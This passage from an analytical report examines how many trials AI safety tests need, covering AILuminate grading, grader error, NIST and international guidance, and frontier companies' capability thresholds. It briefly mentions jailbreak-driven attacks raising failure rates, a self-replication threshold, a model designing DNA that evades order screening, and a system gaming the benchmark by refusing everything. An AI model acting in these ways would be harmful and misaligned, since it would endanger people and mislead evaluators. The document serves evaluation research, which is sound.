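The hazard grades also produce many false alarms. A system that fails on 0.01 percent of prompts in every category, a tenth of the limit, has only a 30 percent chance of getting Excellent on all 12 hazards.

As in the Chinese content test, averaging can hide failures concentrated in one category. If all 11 permitted failures were instructions for weapons, the system would fail on 1.1 percent of the weapons prompts and still be graded Excellent overall. Only the separate weapons grade, which would drop to Very Good, would show the problem.

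Some of the prompts may also be related, because suppliers could write several variants of one seed prompt as long as the variants were not essentially the same. If the 1,000 prompts for a hazard came in groups of five with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the effective sample size would be about 714, and the upper bound after a clean result would rise to about 0.42 percent. Ghosh and colleagues list inflating the prompt count with small changes to root prompts as one way benchmarks go wrong, and they suggest stating the number of root prompts and templates.

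The same list includes the risk of having too few prompts to find rare critical events. The suggested responses are to choose the number of prompts by statistical analysis or to tell users that the benchmark is not meant for rare events. The second would describe the hazard grades more accurately.

### What a relative limit allows

Sampling error is a small problem for grades below Excellent. A system with a true failure rate of 14 percent on the English weapons prompts has about a 5 percent chance of scoring 12.2 percent or less and getting Very Good. The chance is 24 percent if the true rate is 13 percent. But the reference score is also an estimate. If 1,000 prompts gave a reference score of 24.4 percent, the reference's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 21.7 to 27.1 percent, which would put the limit for Very Good between 10.9 and 13.5 percent. Using the same prompts for both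 systems probably cancels some of this error, since a harder set raises both scores.

The larger problem is that the limits allow many failures. A system that fails on 0.2 percent of the weapons prompts gets the same weapons grade as one that fails on 12 percent. Across the 12 hazards, the English reference scores range from 11.1 percent for hate to 24.4 percent for weapons and average 18.7 percent. The overall limit for Very Good is therefore probably near 9 percent, or about 1,100 failures in 12,000 responses. The true failure rates are likely lower, because the grader tends to flag acceptable responses. The prompts are also written to provoke failures, as in the Chinese test.

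A system's relative grade can change even if the system stays the same. A system that fails on 10 percent of the weapons prompts is Very Good against a reference failure rate of 24.4 percent. If the reference rate fell to 12 percent, the system would be Good; at 6 percent it would be Fair, and at 3 percent it would be Poor.

If the prompts and grader stay fixed, adding new accessible systems can lower the reference but never raise it, because adding scores to a group cannot raise its second-lowest score. New prompts, a new grader or another language can raise or lower it. In MLCommons' *French (France) official benchmark for general purpose AI chat model (V1.0)*, the limit for Very Good on suicide and self-harm is 11.4 percent, compared with 7.5 percent in English. For intellectual property, it is 5.8 percent in French and 9.1 percent in English. A system that fails on 10 percent of suicide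 prompts in both languages would therefore be Very Good in French but only Good in English. The prompts also differ between the languages, so a system with the same failure rate in both may not be equally safe in both.

Using the second-best accessible system as the reference also makes a large difference to the grades. Google's Gemma 2 9b is small enough to count as accessible and is rated Very Good in English, so its failure rate is at most half the reference's. If MLCommons had used the best accessible system instead, the current reference system would have at least twice the new reference's failure rate and would drop from Good to Fair or Poor. Many other systems rated Good would also drop.

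If accessible models become very safe, the scale will no longer separate Very Good from Excellent. Once the reference reaches 0.2 percent, half of it is 0.1 percent, so every system that qualifies for Very Good also meets the limit for Excellent. MLCommons would then need a stricter top grade and many more prompts.

MLCommons ties each official score to a version of the benchmark so that old grades don't mislead people. Publishers must declare results from withdrawn versions obsolete and unsuitable for safety decisions. This works only if MLCommons issues a new version when the reference improves. If the reference stays fixed while models get safer, a grade of Good will reflect an earlier year's standard of safety.

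### Errors by the grader

So far the calculations have assumed that the grader is always right. Let s be its sensitivity, the share of violating responses that it flags, and f its false-positive rate, the share of acceptable responses that it flags by mistake. A proportion p of responses are violations, and the grader catches s of them. The remaining 1 − p are acceptable, and it wrongly flags f of those. The observed failure rate is the sum:

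q = p × s + (1 − p) × f

When p is tiny, almost all responses are non-violating, so even a small f can account for most of the observed rate. With a true failure rate of 0.1 percent, a sensitivity of 95 percent and a false-positive rate of 1 percent, the observed rate is 1.09 percent. The grader would flag about 131 of 12,000 responses, and only about 11 of those would be real violations.

Ghosh and colleagues chose an evaluator that rarely misses violations and accepted a high false-positive rate in exchange. They say that evaluator error is the largest source of error they have observed, but they give no figure for sensitivity or the false-positive rate, so the error rates in the next table are illustrative.

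| True failure rate | Share of violations missed | Share of acceptable responses flagged | Observed failure rate | Chance of Excellent overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to miss | 0.05% | 0.05% | 98% |
| 0 | none to miss | 0.1% | 0.1% | 46% |
| 0 | none to miss | 1% | 1% | almost 0 |
| 0.05% | 5% | 0.05% | 0.097% | 50% |
| 0.2% | none | none | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| 0.2% | 50% | none | 0.1% | 46% |

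If the grader's false-positive rate is above 0.1 percent, even a perfectly safe system will, on average, exceed the limit for Excellent. For such a system to get Excellent overall 95 percent of the time, the grader could wrongly flag at most about one acceptable response in 1,700. For a single hazard with no failures allowed, it could wrongly flag at most about one in 19,500. A grader with a "high" false-positive rate is very unlikely to be nearly that accurate, so the absence of Excellent grades may partly reflect the grader's errors.

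MLCommons says in its FAQ that the benchmark has enough prompts to limit the impact of false judgements. More prompts reduce random variation, but they don't reduce the grader's average error. A grader that flags 1 percent of acceptable responses will still flag about 1 percent of them in a test of a million prompts.

Ghosh and colleagues have a better argument for the relative grades. The same grader judges the reference systems, so its bias affects both scores and distorts their ratio much less. How much less depends on the kind of error. If the grader only misses violations, both scores shrink by the factor s and the ratio is exactly right. Wrong flags don't cancel this way, and most of this grader's errors are wrong flags.

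Suppose the grader catches 95 percent of violations and wrongly flags 10 percent of acceptable responses. A reference with a true violation rate of 20 percent then has a measured rate of 27 percent. A system with a true rate of 5 percent has a measured rate of about 14 percent, so its ratio to the reference rises from 0.25 to 0.53 and its grade falls from Very Good to Good. A system with a true rate of 65 percent has a measured rate of about 65 percent, so its ratio falls from 3.25 to 2.4 and its grade improves from Poor to Fair. Wrong flags pull every ratio towards 1, and they distort the ratios more as the reference improves. If the reference's true rate fell to 5 percent, a system with no violations would have a ratio of 0.7 and could not get Very Good.

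A system's grade is uncertain when its score is near a grade boundary. Ghosh and colleagues use the grader's two error rates to calculate upper and lower limits for the score, then use those limits to calculate the corresponding ratios and grades. The resulting band was wider than they expected, can span several grades, and widens as the score gets worse. It includes only grader error, not the uncertainty from the choice of prompts or the randomness in a system's responses, either of which may also be substantial.

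### Remedies

If testers know the grader's error rates, they can solve the formula for the true failure rate:

p = (q − f) / (s − f)

This is practical when failures are common, but when the failure rate is near 0.1 percent, it requires a very precise estimate of the false-positive rate, f. Measuring a false-positive rate of 1 percent to within 0.05 percentage points at 95 percent confidence would take about 150,000 acceptable responses with reliable labels.

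If people rechecked only the flagged responses, they would have far less work. In the earlier example with 131 flags, three people per response would make about 390 judgements, compared with 36,000 for the whole test. This recheck would remove most of the wrong flags, and it suits a grader that rarely misses a violation. MLCommons currently uses human ratings of a small share of responses to check and improve the grader.

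Human raters also make mistakes. MLCommons trained its grader on labels decided by a majority of three raters. If each rater were wrong 5 percent of the time, independently, the majority would be wrong 0.7 percent of the time, seven times the rate that the top grade is supposed to detect. With five raters, the figure would be about 0.12 percent. But raters who work from the same unclear guidelines will tend to make the same mistakes, so adding raters would help less than it would if their errors were independent. Ghosh and colleagues propose more raters per response, clearer instructions, a more accurate grader, estimates of the other sources of error, and a severity scale instead of the yes-or-no label.

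None of these changes would stop a system from getting Excellent by refusing every prompt. MLCommons acknowledges that this is possible but considers such a system an outlier. Unlike the Chinese standard, the benchmark sets no limit on over-refusal.

Even with a better grader, the test would still exclude expert attackers. Ghosh and colleagues expect that such attackers would get a substantially higher failure rate by adapting to a particular model. In a preliminary study for the benchmark, the company PRISM Eval raised the effectiveness of its prompts from 8 to 78 percent in fewer than five rounds of automated improvement. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that several leading models were rated Good or Very Good under standard use, but that safety fell in every model tested with jailbreaks. A system that earned Excellent on the 12,000 prompts could still fail often against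 a persistent attacker.

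## American, European and international guidance without fixed numbers

The Chinese standard and AILuminate both publish numbers that an outsider can check a test against. Official guidance in the United States and Europe mostly leaves the trial count to the evaluator and advises on how to choose it and report the result. Much of it comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST's guidelines on AI testing are voluntary.

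### What the documents ask for

NIST released the first draft of its guidance on automated benchmarks, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026. The draft is for technical staff at organisations that develop, deploy or test AI systems, according to NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) says CAISI wants these evaluators to report confidence intervals or standard errors and to avoid claims that go beyond what the benchmark measures. The evaluator chooses the number of trials per item. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers who study the reliability of AI agents, notes that the draft treats this choice mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty.

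The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* followed in July 2026. The Network has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union, and it completed the document around a meeting in Seoul, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The document builds on the American draft, so its advice is similar. The members' earlier list of agreed points already reflected CAISI's work, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026).

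The International Network tells evaluators to run several trials per item, balance the number against their budget and document the choice. For the number of items, it recommends power analysis "where possible". It also recommends reporting results with an interval or standard error, and suggests worst-case statistics for risk assessments. The glossary lists preregistration, which means settling the research approach before collecting data, as best practice. The document excludes the interpretation of results, although preregistration would be a natural time to set a pass threshold. It also excludes tests of safeguards and of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, where evaluators are most likely to look for rare failures.

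Evaluators often adjust prompts and settings to bring out a model's best performance, and if they do this on the items they later report, the score will be too high. The Network therefore suggests using 70 to 80 percent of the items for tuning and only 20 to 30 percent for the final result. This leaves fewer trials for the final result, for example 200 to 300 items from a 1,000-item test. If none of them produced a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 1 to 1.5 percent, compared with 0.3 percent for all 1,000. The Network adds in a footnote that the percentages are a rule of thumb and that the absolute size of each set usually matters more.

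According to the International Network's summary, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has an appendix under which developers must show that their evaluations have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Roughly, the result must be correct for the test conditions, carry over to real use, and come out the same when someone repeats the work. With a small sample, a result can fail to reproduce by chance alone. If two laboratories each ran 100 trials on a model with a 1 percent failure rate and passed it only if it never failed, they would reach opposite verdicts 46 percent of the time. The reproducibility requirement therefore implies a minimum sample size, which the evaluator has to work out.

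Two other NIST projects are even more general. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) presents a draft, NIST AI 200-2, with a four-stage method for organisations to design assessments around their own objectives. NIST's *Outline* (2025) is a plan for an AI testing standard that NIST intends to propose to the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. NIST does not expect that standard to prescribe methods or technical details, because the field is changing too quickly. The outline does acknowledge that complex systems need more tests to support valid conclusions, that budgets limit how many are possible, and that many findings will be only probabilistic. In November 2026, the agency also opened comments on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft about how much AI improves people's ability to carry out tasks.

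### Power analysis, step by step

Power analysis is the only procedure these documents recommend that produces a trial count. Power is the chance that a test detects a difference of a given size if that difference exists. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a summary of Miller's paper, recommends power analysis for questions such as how many items it takes to show that one model outperforms another by 3 percentage points.

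The evaluator first decides which error rates are tolerable. A common choice is a 5 percent chance of reporting a difference when there is none, and 80 percent power. With the 5 percent limit, the evaluator reports a difference only if the measured value is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, where the standard error is the typical amount by which chance shifts the measurement. If the true difference were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the measured one would reach that threshold only half the time. For 80 percent power, it must reach the threshold 80 percent of the time, which requires a true difference 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in total. *Generalizing Gelman's 16× Rule* (Rainey, 2026) uses 2.5, which is correct for a test that looks for a difference in only one direction.

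Next comes the amount of random variation per item. A model that answers correctly with probability a has a variance of a × (1 − a) on each item, which is 0.16 at 80 percent and 0.141 at 83 percent. If the models answer separate sets of items, these add up to 0.301. If they answer the same items, some of the variation cancels, because models tend to find the same questions difficult. With variances v₁ and v₂ and a correlation r between the two models' scores, the variance of the difference on one item is

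v = v₁ + v₂ − 2r√(v₁v₂)

Anthropic found correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between leading models on popular benchmarks. At 0.5, v is 0.151.

The standard error over n items is √(v/n). Setting the difference d equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for n gives

n = (2.8 / d)² × v

To detect a difference of 0.03, the evaluator needs about 1,300 shared items. That number rises to about 1,800 if the correlation is 0.3 and falls to about 800 if it is 0.7. With separate items, the evaluator would need about 2,600 for each model. Larger differences require far fewer items, and about 100 shared items are enough to distinguish accuracies of 80 and 90 percent.

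Comparing subgroups requires far more items. Rainey discusses a rule from the statistician Andrew Gelman that estimating an interaction, such as a gap between two models that is wider in one language than in another, takes 16 times the sample needed for a main effect. The factor of 16 assumes that the gap varies by half its average size, so an evaluator would need about 21,000 items to test whether the 3-point gap differed by 1.5 points between two languages.

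### A large sample for accuracy, a small one for rare failures

A test with 1,300 items is thorough enough for comparing accuracies, but it can miss rare safety failures. Suppose someone copies that number for a safety test, and the model handles all 1,300 prompts safely. The upper bound on its failure rate is 0.23 percent. A model that fails once in 1,000 trials would get the same perfect result 27 percent of the time, and one that fails once in 10,000 would get it 88 percent of the time.

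The table lists the numbers needed for different purposes. The numbers for comparisons are based on 80 percent power and the 5 percent limit, and those for bounds are based on 95 percent confidence and no failures.

| Purpose of the test | Trials needed |
|---|---|
| Distinguish accuracies of 80% and 90%, same items | about 100 per model |
| Distinguish accuracies of 80% and 83%, same items | about 1,300 per model |
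| Show that a failure rate is below 1% | 299 |
| Show that a failure rate is below 0.1% | 2,995 |
| Show that a failure rate is below 0.01% | 29,956 |
| Distinguish failure rates of 0.1% and 0.2%, separate items | about 23,500 per model |

Power analysis also works for rare failures if the evaluator designs it to detect them. The Network recommends power analysis but does not specify which difference or failure rate matters, and that choice largely determines how many trials are needed. An evaluator can do a correct power analysis for a 10-point difference, run 100 trials and then use the same data to call a model safe, even though 100 trials can easily miss rare failures.

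Requiring a confidence interval doesn't always reveal that a test had too few trials. The usual standard error is the standard deviation of the scores divided by the square root of the number of scores. After a run without failures, every score is the same, so the standard deviation is zero, and the 95 percent interval for the failure rate runs from 0 to 0 whether the test had 20 trials or 20,000. *Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) lists this among the known faults of such intervals in small samples. The rule of three avoids it, and guidance on safety tests would be better if it required an interval that still works when there are no failures.

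### The score on the benchmark and the score on everything like it

An evaluator who reports an interval also has to specify which quantity it estimates. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two such quantities, benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the exact items in the test. Generalized accuracy is its performance on the larger set of possible items from which the test's items are a sample.

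Take a test with M items and N trials per item. Let W be the average variance between repeated answers to the same item, and B the variance in the model's chance of success from one item to another. The variance of the measured score is then

W / (M × N) for benchmark accuracy

B / M + W / (M × N) for generalized accuracy

As in Miller's split of the uncertainty, more trials per item reduce only the term with W, the variance within items. For example, a model with 80 percent accuracy on 200 items might have a W of 0.06 and a variance between items, B, of 0.10. With one trial per item, the 95 percent interval is plus or minus 3.4 points for benchmark accuracy and 5.5 points for generalized accuracy. With ten trials per item, the first narrows to 1.1 points but the second only to 4.5.

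Keller and colleagues tested 22 leading language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (a set of science questions), BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. NIST's *New Report* summarises the results. Most evaluators divide the standard deviation by the square root of the number of questions, which on GPQA-Diamond gives intervals that are valid for generalized accuracy but much too wide for benchmark accuracy. Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, so a buyer could read that one model beat another on a test and have no good evidence that it would do so on a new set of similar questions.

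The report also tries generalized linear mixed models, a type of regression that estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty together. These gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than the simpler methods, but they require more assumptions about the data. They also separate variation between repeats of the same question (W) from variation between questions (B). A group of models averaged about 83 percent on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks. Their answers to repeated questions were more consistent on word problems about simple tables than on questions about whether an argument is logically valid, and their results on the table problems varied more from one question to another. An evaluator with a fixed budget should therefore spend more of it on new questions for the table task, and can get more out of repeats for the logic task.

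The regression is of little use for a safety test with no failures, since identical results don't show which items are harder. The distinction between the two accuracies still applies. If a model would always respond safely to all 200 prompts in a test, its failure rate on that test is zero, but its failure rate on similar prompts could still be as high as 1.5 percent. The second rate is the one that matters to someone about to release the model. NIST lets evaluators choose between the two measures and asks only that they state in the report which one they used. It sets no trial count or pass threshold.

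### How many repeats a ranking needs

Advice to "run multiple trials" could mean two trials or two hundred. Hariri and colleagues measured how many trials are needed to rank models. They ran each of 11 models 80 times on every question from four mathematics competitions, treated the ranking by average accuracy over all 80 trials as correct, and used resampling to find the number of trials after which the ranking stopped changing.

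The Bayesian method starts with a uniform prior, which treats every success rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely for each question, and updates it with the results. The resulting ranking is always the same as the ranking by average accuracy, but the method also gives a measure of uncertainty. The ranking became stable after an average of 44 runs on questions from the HMMT 2025 competition and 27 on those from BrUMO 2025. Rankings by pass@k took about 70 and 49 runs respectively, and on the other two competitions they often never settled on the reference ranking.

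Pass@k's disadvantage may come partly from using average accuracy as the reference. A model that solves each problem occasionally can beat a more accurate model on pass@8, and this counts as an error. In the paper's simulations, however, all the methods eventually reached the same ranking, and pass@k still took longer. Each competition has only a few dozen problems, so a ranking that is stable across repeated trials might still change with new problems.

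Most evaluators can't manage anywhere near 27 to 44 runs for long agent tasks. Hariri and colleagues suggest adding trials only until the intervals are narrow enough, and declaring no winner while they overlap. Their uniform prior is unsuitable for estimating rare failures. If a model ran 44 times on each question without failing, its estimated failure rate would still be 1 in 46, or 2.2 percent, however many questions there were. The prior does no harm in a ranking, because it shifts every model's score in the same way. A safety test would need a prior based on earlier evidence, and Hariri and colleagues propose something similar, using results from a related model.

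### What critics of the American draft wanted

The comment from Princeton University objects to treating repeated trials as an optional setting. It cites a study of 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with more than 500 benchmark runs and five runs per task. The researchers measured reliability with twelve metrics in four groups: consistency between runs, robustness to changes in wording or faults in the surrounding software, the model's ability to predict its own failures, and the severity of those failures.

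Accuracy rose steadily in models released between early 2024 and late 2025, while overall reliability improved only slightly. Agents often coped with real technical faults, such as a service timing out, but failed when someone reworded an instruction without changing its meaning. Most could not predict which tasks they would get wrong. In a simulated customer service benchmark, the most common violations involved money, such as incorrect charges or refunds. The researchers call their findings preliminary, and newer models may do better.

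Repeated runs show a difference that an average doesn't, as in the earlier comparison of pass@k and pass^k. An agent that always fails the same 30 percent of tasks and passes the rest has the same average pass rate as an agent with a 70 percent chance of passing each task. If each task is run five times, the first agent gets the same result all five times on every task, while the second does so on only about 17 percent of tasks. A company can avoid giving the first agent the tasks it always fails, but it can't do this with the second, which might fail any task.

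Five runs are enough to make this distinction across a large set of tasks, but they provide very little information about any single task. An agent that fails a task 10 percent of the time has a 59 percent chance of completing it five times in a row, and five successes are compatible with a failure rate as high as 45 percent. The comment's case for multiple runs is therefore much stronger than any case for choosing five. The International Network excludes most questions about agents from its document and refers readers to the same Princeton study.

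The researchers also found that grading errors distort reliability scores. If the answer key is wrong, an agent that solves a task and is confident in its solution will look overconfident, however many trials are run. When the researchers removed tasks with known errors from the customer service benchmark, nearly every agent's predictability score improved.

Princeton University wants NIST to look to aviation, where a system cannot enter service until it meets a reliability target that depends on the consequences of failure. It argues that similar thresholds would connect AI evaluations to deployment decisions. In the *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), the National Fair Housing Alliance, a US civil rights group, and 17 other organisations propose stricter standards for AI in areas such as housing, lending and criminal justice, with results reported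 separately for each legally protected group. They also ask NIST to recommend what to do when an evaluation finds that a system causes harm.

Neither comment proposes a trial count, though both proposals would require larger samples. If a 1,000-trial test covers ten groups equally, each group gets 100 trials, and finding no failures in one group bounds its failure rate at 3 percent.

### Whether guidance should set a number

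The main argument for leaving the number open is that evaluations have different purposes. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) presents the freedom to design one's own evaluation as the advantage of NIST AI 200-2 over one-size-fits-all tests. In the table above, a company choosing between two models may need 100 trials, while a developer who wants to rule out a failure rate of one in 10,000 needs 30,000. Any single minimum would waste the company's money or give the developer false assurance. Fixed numbers also become outdated. China extended its content test to every language a service supports but kept the minimum question bank at 2,000.

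The objection to such guidance is that it doesn't stop an evaluator from running a test too small for the claim it supports. Suppose a developer runs 50 safety prompts, sees no failures, records that the budget allowed only 50 and reports an upper bound of 5.8 percent on the failure rate. This follows the advice to weigh trials against cost, document the choice and report uncertainty. A careful reader would see that the test is weak, but a customer who hears only that the model passed would not. Budget is also an accepted reason for choosing a sample size in statistics. *Sample Size Justification*, a chapter of the textbook *Improving Your Statistical Inferences*, covers resource constraints alongside power analysis and planning for a given precision, and it has a section on studies with no justification.

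NIST's advice to qualify claims helps only partly, because it is voluntary and evaluators whose tests are too small have the strongest reason to ignore it. An evaluator who followed it would write that the failure rate on similar prompts is probably below 5.8 percent, instead of writing that the model is safe.

Guidance could instead set a rule for deriving the trial count from the claim. Before testing, an evaluator would state the confidence level and the highest failure rate that a pass would allow. The formula for trials without failures would then give the minimum trial count. Engineering standards that fix confidence levels already work similarly. The rule would suit small companies as well as large developers, because a weaker claim needs fewer trials. An evaluator could still choose a lenient failure rate, but customers and regulators would see it and could object before testing began.

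## Thresholds in the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google frameworks

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework set out how each company will act on test results. They describe capabilities that could lead to severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and the safeguards a model needs once it has them. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* counts 11 other companies that have adopted similar frameworks since Anthropic published the first one in 2023. Each company chooses its own thresholds, tests its own models and decides what the results mean.

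Most current thresholds are descriptions in words, and a company decides whether a model fits the description after looking at the results of many tests together.

| Company | Threshold | How the company states it | Recent finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | CB-2 | Help with making novel chemical or biological weapons | Claude Opus 5.5 has not reached it |
| Anthropic | AI research and development | AI doubles the pace of AI progress | Claude Opus 5.5 has not reached it |
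| OpenAI | Critical, cybersecurity | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step | GPT-6 Astra has reached it |
| Google DeepMind | Alert threshold, cybersecurity | A level below the critical one | Gemini 3.1 Pro has reached it |
| Google DeepMind | Critical Capability Level, cybersecurity | The least capability that could play a role in severe harm | Gemini 3.1 Pro has not reached it |

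### From a score to a judgement at Anthropic

The first version of Anthropic's policy, released in September 2023, treated a 50 percent success rate over a list of tasks as an early sign that a model could copy itself and keep running without human help. An outsider with the same tasks could have checked the result. The threshold also needs a trial count, because chance affects the result. With 50 attempts in total, a model whose true success rate is 50 percent falls short of the threshold 44 percent of the time, and one with a rate of 60 percent falls short 6 percent of the time.

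In a review of the policy's first year, Anthropic said it had replaced these tasks with tests that better represented work taking an expert two to eight hours. In March 2025 it set two thresholds for AI research, one for fully automating entry-level research work and one for dramatically speeding up progress. The company rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, and version 3.3, the latest it lists, took effect in May. The research threshold now concerns the pace of AI progress in the world. Anthropic first described it as compressing two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one, then clarified that it meant progress in AI capabilities, not the productivity of researchers.

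No test directly measures the doubling that Anthropic uses as a threshold. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that internal measures did not show a sustained doubling caused by AI. Two months later, the company decided that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold either. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) disputes this decision and cites an estimate by the outside evaluator METR that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly up to 3. If METR's estimate measures the same thing as the threshold, the model is below the threshold on the central figure and above it on the high one. A threshold of 2 settles such a case only if the policy also specifies which figure counts. For a safety decision, it should probably be the high one, for the same reason that testers report an upper bound after a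 run with no failures.

Anthropic's biological and chemical thresholds are even less tied to a score. CB-1 covers help with known weapons, and CB-2 covers help with novel ones. Anthropic treats its recent models as having CB-1 capabilities and applies the corresponding safeguards, so what remains to be decided is whether they reach CB-2. When it released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, Anthropic judged that the model fell short of CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". Claude Opus 5.5 also fell short, according to its card, because it differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1 and still had several weaknesses that had kept the earlier model below the threshold.

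A reasonable case for using judgement is that a fixed list of tasks goes out of date, and a model may fail the tasks for reasons unrelated to the danger. GovAI's analysis of version 3.0 concludes that being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments a company won't follow in practice. But outsiders can calculate the false-pass rate of a numerical rule but not of a judgement. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, observes that the policy relies on flexibility and a "strong argument", and that Anthropic can change it at any time, so it depends on trust. Anthropic shares some of these worries, and wrote in February 2026 that ruling out that a model had reached its AI research threshold had come to require assessments "more subjective than we would like".

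Since version 3.2, the policy has let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee Anthropic, request an external review of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers. The reviewers can test the reports' arguments, but without a stated threshold they have to decide for themselves how strong those arguments need to be.

### A biology trial with 32 participants

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced its newest models in November. Both are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. The system card includes a trial in which people worked with Mythos 5.2 on a scenario about either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare earths, and graders scored their reports. Mowshowitz quotes the main results.

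In the bacteriophage scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have completed the task within 16 hours without the model, and in the rare-earth scenario 14 of 16 said the same. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. No report had yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model was good at reviewing literature and analysing data, but poor at judging which ideas were new and which technical details mattered.

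These samples are small. Thirteen of 16 is 81 percent, with a 95 percent interval of 54 to 96 percent, and the interval for 14 of 16 is 62 to 98 percent. The true intervals are probably wider, because some participants worked in teams and teammates tend to give similar answers. The feasibility scores matter more to the decision, because one workable plan is worse than many unworkable ones. Even if each of the 32 participants had submitted a separate report and none had scored above 3, the true share of such reports scoring above 3 could still be as high as 9 percent. With eight reports, it could be as high as 31 percent.

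The trial also has only two test items, which are its two scenarios. The participants are repeats within each scenario, so adding more of them would not show what happens with another kind of agent. A larger trial would be expensive because it needs experts for days at a time, and the money might be better spent on more scenarios with fewer people in each.

Mowshowitz agrees that the model does not reach CB-2, but wants Anthropic to say what higher number would have changed its mind. Without that number, readers can see that Mythos 5.2 did better than Opus 5.5, but not how close either came to CB-2. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* complains more broadly that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic usually don't explain why results that often look strong indicate safety, especially for biological threats and cyberattacks. Announcing a threshold before the trial,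 such as any report scoring 5 or more for feasibility, would address much of this complaint. The graders would still use judgement, but Anthropic could no longer choose the standard after seeing the scores.

### How often a test misses an occasional success

A model that can sometimes carry out a dangerous task may still fail every attempt in a test. Earlier reports from Anthropic used up to 30 attempts per task, and Google's used between 5 and 30. If one success is enough to show the capability, as in pass@k, the chance of missing it in k attempts is (1 − s)^k, where s is the success rate per attempt.

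| Success rate per attempt | Missed in 5 attempts | In 10 | In 30 | In 100 | Attempts needed to miss it at most 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 90% | 74% | 37% | 299 |
| 5% | 77% | 60% | 21% | 0.6% | 59 |
| 10% | 59% | 35% | 4% | under 0.1% | 29 |
| 20% | 33% | 11% | 0.1% | under 0.1% | 14 |

Thirty attempts are about right for a task that the model can do one time in ten. Five attempts will miss that capability more often than not, and even 30 will usually miss it if the model succeeds only one time in a hundred.

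Whether a 1 percent success rate is dangerous depends on how many attempts an attacker can make. Someone trying to break into a computer can often check immediately whether an attempt worked and run hundreds more. With 300 attempts at 1 percent each, the attacker has a 95 percent chance of at least one success. Someone following instructions for a biological agent may need weeks of laboratory work to find out whether the instructions work, so an unreliable model is much less useful to them.

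This gives a way to choose the number of attempts. Suppose that the concern is an attacker who can try K times and has an even chance of succeeding at least once. Then (1 − s)^K = 0.5. The tester wants to miss such a model at most 5 percent of the time, so (1 − s)^n must be at most 0.05, and

n = K × ln(0.05) / ln(0.5) = 4.3 × K

The tester therefore needs more than four times as many attempts as the attacker. Thirty failed attempts rule out a model that would give an attacker an even chance of succeeding within about seven tries. A test of that size is poorly suited to cybersecurity, where attackers can easily automate many more attempts, although testers can too.

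When a test has several tasks, a pass threshold such as "half of the tasks" is incomplete without the number of attempts allowed per task. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of success per attempt on each of 12 tasks, and must solve at least six to reach the threshold. If one success is enough to solve a task, the model almost never reaches the threshold with one attempt per task. It does so 36 percent of the time with five attempts, 92 percent with ten, and practically always with 30.

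Partial successes can reveal a capability that the final score misses. If a task has four steps and the model completes each 30 percent of the time, it completes all four in only 0.8 percent of attempts, and there is a 78 percent chance that none of 30 attempts succeeds. Scoring each step separately would quickly show that the model can do each one. *Section 2*, a summary of the safety tests in Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports a similar result. The model could design DNA sequences that assembled properly or ones that evaded the screening of DNA orders, but it could not reliably do both. "Not reliably" doesn't specify the success rate, which matters because a model that managed both in a quarter of its designs would have a 94 percent chance of at least one success in ten, though an attacker might not know which design had succeeded.

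### Alert thresholds and safety margins

Companies know that a test can understate what a model can do, and one precaution is to act before the score reaches the level of concern. Google DeepMind (2024) announced that it would define Critical Capability Levels and run "early warning evaluations" often enough to detect when a model was approaching one. An alert threshold is the score that triggers the warning. In version 2.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind provided for further assessment of models that reached an alert threshold, with most responses centred on security and deployment measures.

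Google's model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which has since been superseded, disclosed that the model had reached the alert threshold for cybersecurity but not the critical level, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms and policies. The score therefore prompted a closer review, which led to the judgement about the critical level. According to ConductAtlas's summary of the framework, Google must prepare safeguards for a critical capability and write a safety case, an argument that the safeguards have reduced severe risk to an acceptable level. A corporate governance body must approve the case before general release.

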